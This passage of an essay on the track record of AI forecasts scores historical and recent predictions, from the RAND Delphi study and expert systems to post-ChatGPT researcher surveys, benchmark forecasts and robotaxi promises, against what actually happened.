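Many systems seemed to be short-lived because users did not accept them, developers left, the move from development to maintenance caused trouble, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because they missed their technical or economic goals. MYCIN had failed to reach the clinic for similar reasons.

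Small systems like most of DuPont's may have fared differently from those in the study, because a program had to be fairly prominent to get into the catalog. Companies also abandon ordinary software when priorities change or a key programmer leaves. Without a comparison group of ordinary software from the same years, it is hard to know how unusual it was for so many expert systems to disappear within five years.

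Gill's findings support the view that this wave's forecasts failed mainly on deployment. Its promoters were mostly selling useful programs for narrow jobs, not forecasting human-level machines, and many of those programs worked. On this view, buyers' disappointment with expert systems is the wrong precedent for doubting a forecast of general ability today.

Some evidence goes against this view. Japan's Fifth Generation planners promised computers that would converse and understand pictures, which goes far beyond configuring orders. Boden expected that AI could potentially apply to every job in which human contact was not essential. Some buyers also misunderstood what narrow systems were. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described a real-estate developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-system companies. The developer believed these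 programs already contained everything an expert knew. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

The managerial problems Gill found also had a technical side. Expert systems could not learn from new cases or update their own rules, so a company that lost a system's developers could lose the system too. Forecasters who looked only at test performance overestimated both the market for these systems and their ability to stay accurate as products and medicines changed. That mistake is far from a failed forecast of general intelligence, but it is a good reason to ask how much work any narrow system will take to keep running.

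### The panel in Austin

In August 1984, at the main American AI conference, Drew McDermott chaired a panel on whether excessive expectations would end in an "AI winter". The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that most of the speakers were fairly optimistic and that Marvin Minsky was not on the panel. Popular accounts such as *AI winter* (2021) instead describe Schank and Minsky warning the business community there that disappointment would certainly follow.

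Schank was the most worried. He thought large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. When these groups produced less than their employers expected, he predicted, executives would complain to senior Pentagon officials and research money would dry up. He considered press coverage irrelevant. He also admitted that his own forecasts had been poor. Ten years earlier he had believed he could solve certain problems within a decade, and now he thought they might take more than fifty years.

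DARPA's Ronald Ohlander expected many failures and a "shakeout" among makers of machines and expert-system tools, with enough successes to keep people interested. He was right about the shakeout but less accurate about his own agency. When an audience member recalled that DARPA had cut back its speech-understanding research in the 1970s after people judged the project a failure, Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil". A little over three years later, DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle.

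John McDermott, the creator of XCON, questioned the premise that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He argued that people who expected a perfect system and got a helpful one would become better informed, and that others would keep trying as long as a reasonable fraction of projects succeeded. His argument was sensible, and the one-third of Gill's systems that survived fit it. But he assumed that customers would judge the technology by its benefits, while investors and executives were comparing it with what they had been promised.

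Somebody in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON, and added, "I don't see any." McDermott, one of the field's most successful developers, named several, including a few more at DEC. For those outside DEC, he did not know how regularly people used them or how much money they saved. An investor needed those figures to forecast the market.

The warnings did little to correct the forecasts, probably mainly because none of the panelists estimated how many systems would still be in use in 1990 or how much companies would spend on them. An analyst with a sales forecast therefore had nothing to replace it with. The panelists were discussing how disappointment might arise and whether it would hurt research funding. Drew McDermott had also told the audience that even a milder version of the collapse he described was unlikely.

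Knowing about hype in general did not help much either. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, told its clients that AI was certain to go through a cycle that Ada Lovelace had described in the nineteenth century, in which people first overrate a new invention and then undervalue it. It added that the difficulty was determining "exactly where we are in the cycle". Without knowing that, clients could not tell from the forecast whether to buy or sell.

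Financial incentives made the problem worse. Schank told the audience that he "got scared and started a company at the same time". He could have done both without hypocrisy, since someone can expect a boom to end badly and still expect to profit from it first. But many of the people best placed to lower the forecasts were earning money while the forecasts stayed high. A skeptic with nothing to sell would have had less to lose, but also less access to sales figures.

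Near the end of the discussion, a man from one of the country's largest companies assured Schank that his four-person group would choose modest applications and was already trying to drop the term "AI". "We're not fools," he said. Schank replied that he wished he could check back in two years to see how it had worked out. Gill's 1995 survey was a similar follow-up for the industry as a whole.

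## How large the errors were, and how the surviving record misleads

Gill could check on the expert systems of 1987 after only five years. Forecasts for decades ahead take much longer to check, and by then people mostly remember the famous ones. Most of the dates forecast in the 1964 RAND study have now passed, and it is a fairer test because Gordon and Helmer published whole lists of the developments their panels expected, including the dull ones.

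### Scoring the RAND forecasts

The automation panel's median forecast for the automated lookup of legal information was 1978. If it arrived in 1995, by which time computer searches were routine for many lawyers, the signed error is 1995 − 1978, or +17 years. A 17-year error is much worse in a forecast for next year than in one for the next century, so the slip ratio divides the actual wait by the forecast wait, both counted from the year of the forecast. The panel made its forecast in 1964 and expected a wait of 14 years. With arrival in 1995, the actual wait was 31 years, and the slip ratio is 31/14, or about 2.2. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a ratio below 1 means the capability arrived sooner than forecast.

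The size of the error depends heavily on the choice of 1995 as the arrival date. Lexis, a commercial service that let lawyers search the full text of court decisions, started in 1973. If 1973 is the arrival date, the signed error is −5 years and the slip ratio is 9/14, or about 0.6. The experts were therefore somewhat too pessimistic about what computers would be able to do and much too optimistic about how soon most lawyers would use them. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel about "actual implementation", which is a reason to prefer the later date, but the item itself fits either date.

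The table below applies the same arithmetic to five of the automation panel's 25 developments. The arrival years are judgments, and others could defend different ones.

| Development | Median forecast | Judged arrival | Signed error | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of all aircraft by air traffic control | 1974 | 1975, when computers tracked radar targets at all the main U.S. en-route centers | +1 | 1.1 |
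| Automated legal look-up | 1978 | 1995, when it was routine for many lawyers | +17 | 2.2 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1978 or 1979 | 2016, when Google began using neural networks for translation | +37 or +38 | About 3.6 |
| Widespread robot services, including in the home | 1988 | Not by 2026 | At least +38 | At least 2.6 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Not by 2026 | At least +16 | At least 1.3 |

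The last two forecasts are censored, meaning that the predicted event has not happened yet and only a minimum error is known. If household robots become common in 2035, for example, the error will be 47 years. Leaving these forecasts out of an average would remove some of the worst errors, but entering them at their current minimum would treat the robots as if they had arrived this year. A median is more reliable here because the median of the five ratios cannot be below 2.2, whatever the two unfinished ratios turn out to be. Five items are still too few to represent all 25.

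Each date is also the year by which the middle expert gave the development an even chance of happening. About half of a well-calibrated panel's predicted developments should arrive late, so one late arrival is not evidence of bias. All five in the table were late, which is more suspicious, though the count would be four if the legal item were read differently.

### How wording changes the score

The full item about robots was the "widespread use of robot services" for collecting refuse, as "household slaves", as sewer inspectors and so on. Cities do send camera robots down sewers, and households had bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners by 2014. A lenient judge could accept 2014 as the arrival date, for an error of 26 years, but a vacuum cleaner does much less than a household servant. Gordon and Helmer seem to have had the same difficulty deciding what counts, since their sketch of the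 year 2000 included "many menial robot services" but household robots appeared only in their sketch of 2100.

The aircraft item has the opposite problem, because its error is small only if "all aircraft" means the traffic that controllers handle. Light aircraft can still fly in much of the United States without a transponder, the device that identifies them to controllers, so on a literal reading the forecast is off by more than 50 years.

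Two panels gave dates for machine translation. The science panel expected "automated language translators" between 1971 and 1975, while the automation panel, whose item specified correct grammar, said 1978 or 1979. The grammar requirement may explain the later date, but the panels also differed by ten years (2010 against 2020) on an identically worded item about the link between brain and computer. The whole gap between the translation dates could therefore be due to the panels having different experts.

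The size of the error depends much more on whether the translator had to produce correct grammar. Euratom had installed the Georgetown translation system in 1963, so a crude automated translator already existed when the panels answered. If that system counts, the science panel's date was eight to twelve years too late. If correct grammar is required, the automation panel's date was nearly four decades too early.

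Some of the automation panel's other forecasts did better. It expected newspapers to be printed in the home by facsimile around 2000 to 2010, later than a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. By the late 1990s, anyone with an internet connection and a printer could print the day's news at home. Even on a generous view of what chatbots could do, no machine reached that IQ score until the 2020s, so the panel had the order wrong.

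The panel's date for "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" was also roughly 2000 to 2010. Nobody built the highways, but in 2015 Tesla released software that steered a car along a highway lane under the driver's supervision. If that counts as an adaptive autopilot, the experts were only 5 to 15 years too early. Their questionnaire answers on this subject were far more accurate than the publicity from RCA, which told readers of its magazine in 1958 to expect automatic highway driving within a decade or two.

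The study's experts also made large errors on subjects unrelated to AI. The science panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, and three-quarters of its members gave it at least an even chance by 2000. No fusion plant supplies electricity in 2026, so the slip ratio is already at least 2.8, slightly worse than the minimum for robots. Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the world in 1984 included a permanent base on the moon. Their population panel, in contrast, underestimated growth, with a median forecast of about 5.1 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

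### Anonymous answers from the early 1970s

In the 1972 survey, 27 percent of computer scientists expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later. Michie, who reported the results, wrote that 67 people took part. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives 63. The rounded percentages don't quite fit either total, but 16, 19 and 25 people out of 60 would produce them, so perhaps some people skipped the question. A difference of a few people doesn't change the result much.

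By 2022, the roughly 59 percent who had expected such machines within 50 years had all predicted them too early, while the other 42 percent had not yet been proved wrong. The median forecast is uncertain because the survey offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts uses 50 years. If expectations in the middle group were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

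The best-known public statements were more optimistic. AI Impacts examined six predictions from before 1980, and all predicted a wait of less than 30 years, the median for its whole collection. If each prediction independently had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 percent of the time. But the early forecasters were not independent, since several knew each other and worked on similar programs. Most of the six predictions also seem to predate 1971, so the gap may partly reflect the passage of time.

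Later surveys avoid the second problem. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares surveys with public statements from similar groups of people. In one set of interviews, AI researchers gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers who had made public predictions. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest gave about the same dates. The groups do not match exactly, but the difference makes sense because people with a surprising view have more reason to publish it. A historian who relied on published predictions would make the field look somewhat more optimistic than it was.

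Anonymity did not make experts cautious about everything. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. They also ran a Delphi study asking AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of various products would appear. IEEE Spectrum (1974) published some of the prototype dates, which came from 41 experts:

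| Product | Expected prototype | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Late 1970s | Recognize people by voice, fingerprints or face |
| Industrial robot | About 1980 | Inspect and assemble products using sight and touch |
| Universal game player | By 1980 | Learn a new game the way a person would be taught it |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | Diagnose from tests and patients' own answers |
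| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | Teach at close to the level of a human teacher |
| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | Transcribe normal speech as accurately as a human typist |

The forecast for industrial robots was reasonable. General Motors had already demonstrated a machine that used vision to line up a car wheel with the studs on its hub, so more such prototypes by 1980 was a modest forecast. The talking typewriter, forecast for 1985, took much longer. Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997, but it made more mistakes than a good typist. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a program that matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. Counting from 1973, the slip ratio is 2.0 using the 1997 software and 3.6 using the 2016 program.

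The forecast for the game player was even further off. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, but it needed separate training for each and could not play bridge or Monopoly. Even if AlphaZero counts, the wait was 44 years instead of the forecast seven, a slip ratio of more than 6.

The experts' forecasts were most accurate for prototypes that had to work only in one carefully arranged setting, and least accurate for products that had to handle whatever people said or whatever game they chose. As described, the tutor and the typewriter had to perform a whole job almost as well as a human. Anyone who expected both within about 12 years could hardly have believed that machines were far from human thought, unless they believed that teaching and listening required little thought.

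The Delphi method had its own weaknesses. The three rounds took about five hours, and some participants who disliked the questionnaire answered half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise, and most called themselves moderately expert, so modest specialists and overconfident novices received similar weight.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

An old joke about human-level AI is that it is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected the 257 predictions from the literature. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

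Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts were better than other people at predicting AI, and concluded that recent predictions might well share the faults of the failed ones. They found no support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

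The comparison of experts with others rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column did record how each person had reached their prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The last label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had apparently read this label as describing the person rather than the method.

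An AI researcher who explained a prediction with a model could therefore count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general intelligence, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey for Life magazine, counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and several others were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful entries of this kind among the 95, so the groups were still related to expertise. But she thought the sorting was too poor to support a conclusion about experts.

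Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again, by what they worked on:

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, predictions still cluster at about 20 years for every group except "others", but the claim that all kinds of forecaster give similar dates no longer holds. The median for predictions since 2000 is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, though these groups have only 13 and 16 members. The difference is also easy to explain even if neither group knows more, because people who expect human-level machines soon have a better reason to spend their careers on them.

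The original claim would have been too strong even if the spreadsheet had been correct. Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates people predicted, but couldn't measure their accuracy because the event had not happened. Two groups can give the same spread of dates even if the better-informed members of one group are consistently closer to the true date.

Predicting the same wait decade after decade is not necessarily a mistake either. Suppose a forecaster in 1980 thinks the missing ideas have a 3 percent chance of turning up each year. They then have an even chance of appearing within about 23 years. If nothing has happened by 2000 and the forecaster still sees a 3 percent chance each year, the median is still about 23 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable expectations look the same after time has passed. The forecaster would have to explain why 20 years of research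 had not changed the 3 percent, but the joke alone does not show that anyone was careless.

### Why failed forecasts look hastier than they were

AI Impacts uses an example to show a different problem with Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed predictions with all predictions. In its example, equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predict human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. Their forecasting habits don't change, and human-level AI still doesn't exist by the end of 2010.

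| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990: failed | 2000: failed | 2010: failed |
| 1990 | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2020: still open |
| 2000 | 2010: failed | 2020: still open | 2030: still open |

The average wait in all nine forecasts is 20 years. In the six that have failed, it is (10 + 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 10) / 6, or 16.7 years. At the start of 2010, before the forecasts for that year had failed, the average among failures was only 13.3 years. Anyone who studied only the failures would think forecasters used to be more impatient, when the only difference is that short forecasts fail sooner.

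The failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's data should therefore have had shorter predicted waits than the full set, even if forecasters' habits had not changed. Instead, the waits looked similar in both groups. Taken at face value, this suggests that earlier forecasters tended to predict longer waits than later ones, which is nearly the opposite of the inference that new forecasts repeat the old mistakes.

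However, AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them very similar. For any given number of years ahead, the share of people expecting AI by then differed between the two groups by no more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The six predictions from before 1980 put AI unusually few years away. The three comparisons give different results, probably because there are so few old predictions. A rough resemblance between two charts is weak evidence when there are only 15 failures.

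A list of failed forecasts of human-level AI also can't show whether any forecasts were too pessimistic, because until such machines exist, a forecast can only have failed by being too early. Those who said "more than 50 years" in 1972 may have been far too cautious, but nobody can measure their error before the machines arrive. For chess, errors in both directions can be measured because a computer has beaten the world champion. Simon's ten-year forecast was 30 years too early, and anyone who said in 1990 that a computer would never beat the champion was wrong within seven years.

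### Whose forecasts got into the collection

The collection was also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in the edited version by who made them, and said that three groups made about 70 percent of them. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the rest, which would bring the total to 75. The correct number is presumably 19, which also agrees with his 70 percent figure.

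These people had connections to the collectors. MIRI paid for the search and had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders was among the futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors from another community, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different predictions. He came across several more predictions while reading about the period. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection, and his advice applies equally to the cluster at 20 years and the comparison of experts.

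A single person can also make several different forecasts. In 1959 Good's central guess was about 1979, in 1962 it was 1978, and in 1970 it was 1994. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not before the end of the century.

By 1970, 11 years after Good's first guess, his expected date had moved 15 years later. His machine was supposed to far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and no system clearly does so in 2026. The slip ratio is therefore at least 64/16, or 4, for his 1962 forecast and at least 56/24, or about 2.3, for his 1970 forecast. Someone quoting Good can make him look more or less reasonable by choosing which year's forecast to quote. The 1970 forecast will prove more accurate whenever the machine arrives. Good had apparently learned something from the 1960s, but his forecast was still too early.

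Good's 1959 guess of 20 years also depended on an easily overlooked assumption that somebody would build the machine within 100 years, which he called "odds on". The 20-year guess has failed, but the 100-year prediction could still prove right by 2059.

More cautious forecasts from the same years are much less famous. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. This was about right, as Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle, came about 25 years later. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He suggested that this left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that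 the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Licklider gave a range too wide to be wrong, and Shannon predicted that something would not happen. Neither forecast makes a good anecdote about hype. A reader who knows the period only through anecdotes has seen the forecasts that were both specific and badly wrong, and will probably overestimate how wrong the field was.

### Work that experts can schedule

Muehlhauser notes that people in the 1950s and 1960s had less reason than people do now to distrust experts' long-range forecasts. Much of the research showing how poorly experts predict, such as Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, came decades later. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions that help experts judge well, including quick feedback, repeated tasks and problems they can break into parts. People predicting human-level AI usually get no feedback during their careers.

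But some long-range forecasts have been good. RAND's space panel expected a moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and it happened in 1969. The experts knew the program's timetable and trusted it, and their answers for the next 15 years of spaceflight were unusually close together. The panel was much too optimistic about a permanent lunar base, which had no funded plan.

Forecasts about computing also have a better record than the famous failures suggest. In 1967, the year Simon's deadline for a chess champion expired, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they called very likely by 2000. The technology forecaster Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges thought fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communications had. He attributed the higher share to steady improvement in the underlying technologies.

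Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning more work and money of a known kind, from goals that need an insight nobody has had yet. Experts can often predict how long the first kind will take. Chip makers knew roughly how to make the next generation of chips smaller, but nobody in 1964 knew how to make a program understand a sentence. The moon landing needed mostly grind by the time RAND asked about it, and cheap computing needed a great deal of it. Translation and household robots needed new ideas, and the panel could not predict when those would come.

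Forecasters may not know whether their goal needs grind or insight. Those who expected human-level AI when computers matched the brain's processing power assumed that grind would be enough, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that these forecasters often gave no argument for that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala use the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a goal that plainly needs insight, and remark that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such problems.

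## Whether forecasts made since 2015 err in the same direction

Since 2016, AI researchers have predicted in surveys when machines will solve famous mathematical problems and do dozens of everyday tasks, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Funders and forecasting platforms have commissioned other forecasts, and enough have come due to test whether people still expect capabilities too soon, as they would if hype regularly distorted their forecasts. In the surveys and forecasting contests, most of the large errors about capabilities have been in the opposite direction, with machines doing things sooner than forecast.

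### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports Katja Grace's first survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks and when machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence.

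In 2023, Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers' dates were too early for six tasks and too late for another six. Only one error fell outside the range they had been 90 percent sure of: AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. But the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that progress in games and robotics came later than researchers expected, while progress in language and programming came sooner.

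Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 respondents. By Alexander's count in 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks before the new median dates and none after them. The earliest of those dates was 2024, so his count could only detect forecast dates that were too late.

The size of the errors is harder to dismiss. Researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10 percent chance of being achieved so soon. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019 and Scientific American had covered it. Some respondents may have assumed that any task on the list was still unsolved, but that would not explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they placed four to ten years away and which ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, passed.

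Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. A researcher with a firm view of when AI will fold laundry should give the same date in 2016 and 2022 unless there is news, whereas one who always answers "about six years" will give a date six years later in 2022 than in 2016. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between the two. This habit distorted forecasts only a little in 2016, when many of the tasks really were some years off, but it distorted them a lot in 2022.

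### The thirteen-year shift after ChatGPT

Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions in the fall of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The dates below are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
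|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for "every task" moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about a year. A survey by another team in late 2019 had also given 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could be chance.

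Some details suggest that the researchers in 2023 overreacted. Their forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If the researchers had learned that particular abilities were closer, they should have changed those forecasts more. The big change on the general question looks more like a change of mood, since the answers to the specific questions changed so little.

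The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of machines doing "every task" gave a wait of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a wait of 34. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even stranger, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the headline dates depend on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves.

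But wording cannot explain the shift, because the 2022 survey also used both versions. Even the version that produced the longer wait, 34 years, gave a shorter one than the 37 years for both versions combined in 2022. Grace and colleagues also added four publication venues in 2023 and found that this made no notable difference.

The stronger argument for calling the shift a correction is that the old dates were already proving too late. ChatGPT had done in three months what researchers expected to take years. Dates from after the shift have also turned out too late. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. It took three years. Nobody can score the 2047 date until such machines exist or the year passes, but the evidence so far suggests that researchers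 reacted too little to ChatGPT on the questions that can be checked.

### Forecasting test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. They predicted that the best model would score about 13 percent on the MATH competition problems by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, they predicted 57 percent and the best model scored 68 percent.

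According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. He apparently learned a good deal from missing badly on a forecast that could be clearly scored. In 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following July, and the results landed near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

Superforecasters adjusted more slowly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, writing with the institute. The rules rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. The superforecasters again expected too little progress on the benchmarks, while AI researchers did reasonably well. Both groups also predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180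 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive. The experts had started with higher estimates but lowered them after discussion with the others, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Results from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus are more mixed. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 of the contest's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes, so Prieto could calculate what percentage of the probability lay below the true result. For an unbiased forecaster, these percentages should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

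Across all the questions, the forecasters showed no overall bias because their errors in opposite directions canceled out. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. The computing questions included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasters did only slightly better than someone who spread probability evenly over all possible answers. Still, the split between categories is a good reason not to average errors on different kinds of questions.

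### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect the most from AI are the most likely to be misled by hype. In a review written with two other groups, Epoch AI scored 421 such people on their forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
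|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard math problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
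| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores that might alarm people. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which forecasters had given only a 30 percent chance of happening.

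*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open (November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025). The new FrontierMath score of 24 percent was OpenAI's own report about an unreleased product. A forecaster who dismissed that score as publicity and kept the starting point at 2 percent would have had little reason to expect 40 percent a year later.

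In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, a former skeptic, argues that such results are a reason to take this community's stranger predictions seriously. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came third and 14th out of 421 entrants. With that many entrants, some will do very well by luck. The median forecast is better evidence because nobody selected it after seeing the results. Epoch AI also found that entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on these 12-month forecasts as those who expected them later, though a good one-year record does not show that their ten-year forecasts are right.

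### Driverless cars, radiologists and revenue

The best-known failed forecasts since 2015 are about machines taking over jobs. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would run cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. The next month, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

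| Forecast | Due | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford and its partner closed their self-driving company in 2022 | At least +5 |
| Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Human drivers still provide most of them in 2026 | At least +5 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car | At least +6 |
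| AI outperforms radiologists at reading images (Hinton, 2016) | 2021 | Software matches or exceeds them by 2026 | Between 0 and +5 |

Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. A forecaster who had said in 2016 that driverless cars would carry passengers somewhere by 2021 would have been right. Phoenix has wide roads, little rain and almost no snow, and Waymo took years to expand to other cities. It gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, compared with about 830 million on Lyft in 2024. In late 2026 driverless taxis are a common sight in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all other cars.

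Deployment problems such as permits and vehicle costs slowed Waymo, but Musk's forecast failed mainly because Tesla's software was not capable enough. Tesla had already sold hundreds of thousands of cars and could update their software remotely, so with better software it could have deployed many robotaxis quickly. In the terms used for RCA's highway, the cars passed the weak test on time, but the strong test of driving dependably almost anywhere was much harder.

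Hinton's remark on radiologists was nearly right about reading images but wrong about jobs, although AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it simply as missed. Hospitals used the software to help radiologists with a growing workload. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. The reading workload fell by 44 percent, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers.

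Forecasters have underestimated how much people would use AI, as well as what it can do. Revenue measures deployment because it counts what customers pay for, and even Epoch AI's optimistic forecasters expected only about half of the actual figure for 2025. Their starting figure was several months old, but tripling a corrected figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters also expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent.

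Forecasts of capability and deployment have erred in opposite directions in some cases, but not by any general rule. The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of use people were predicting. Forecasts have been too early about machines replacing workers and too late about paid use. A company can sell a chatbot subscription to anyone with a browser, and the customer benefits even if the model helps with only part of a job. Replacing a driver or a radiologist requires a machine that can do the whole job, including the rare cases, and somebody who accepts responsibility when it fails.

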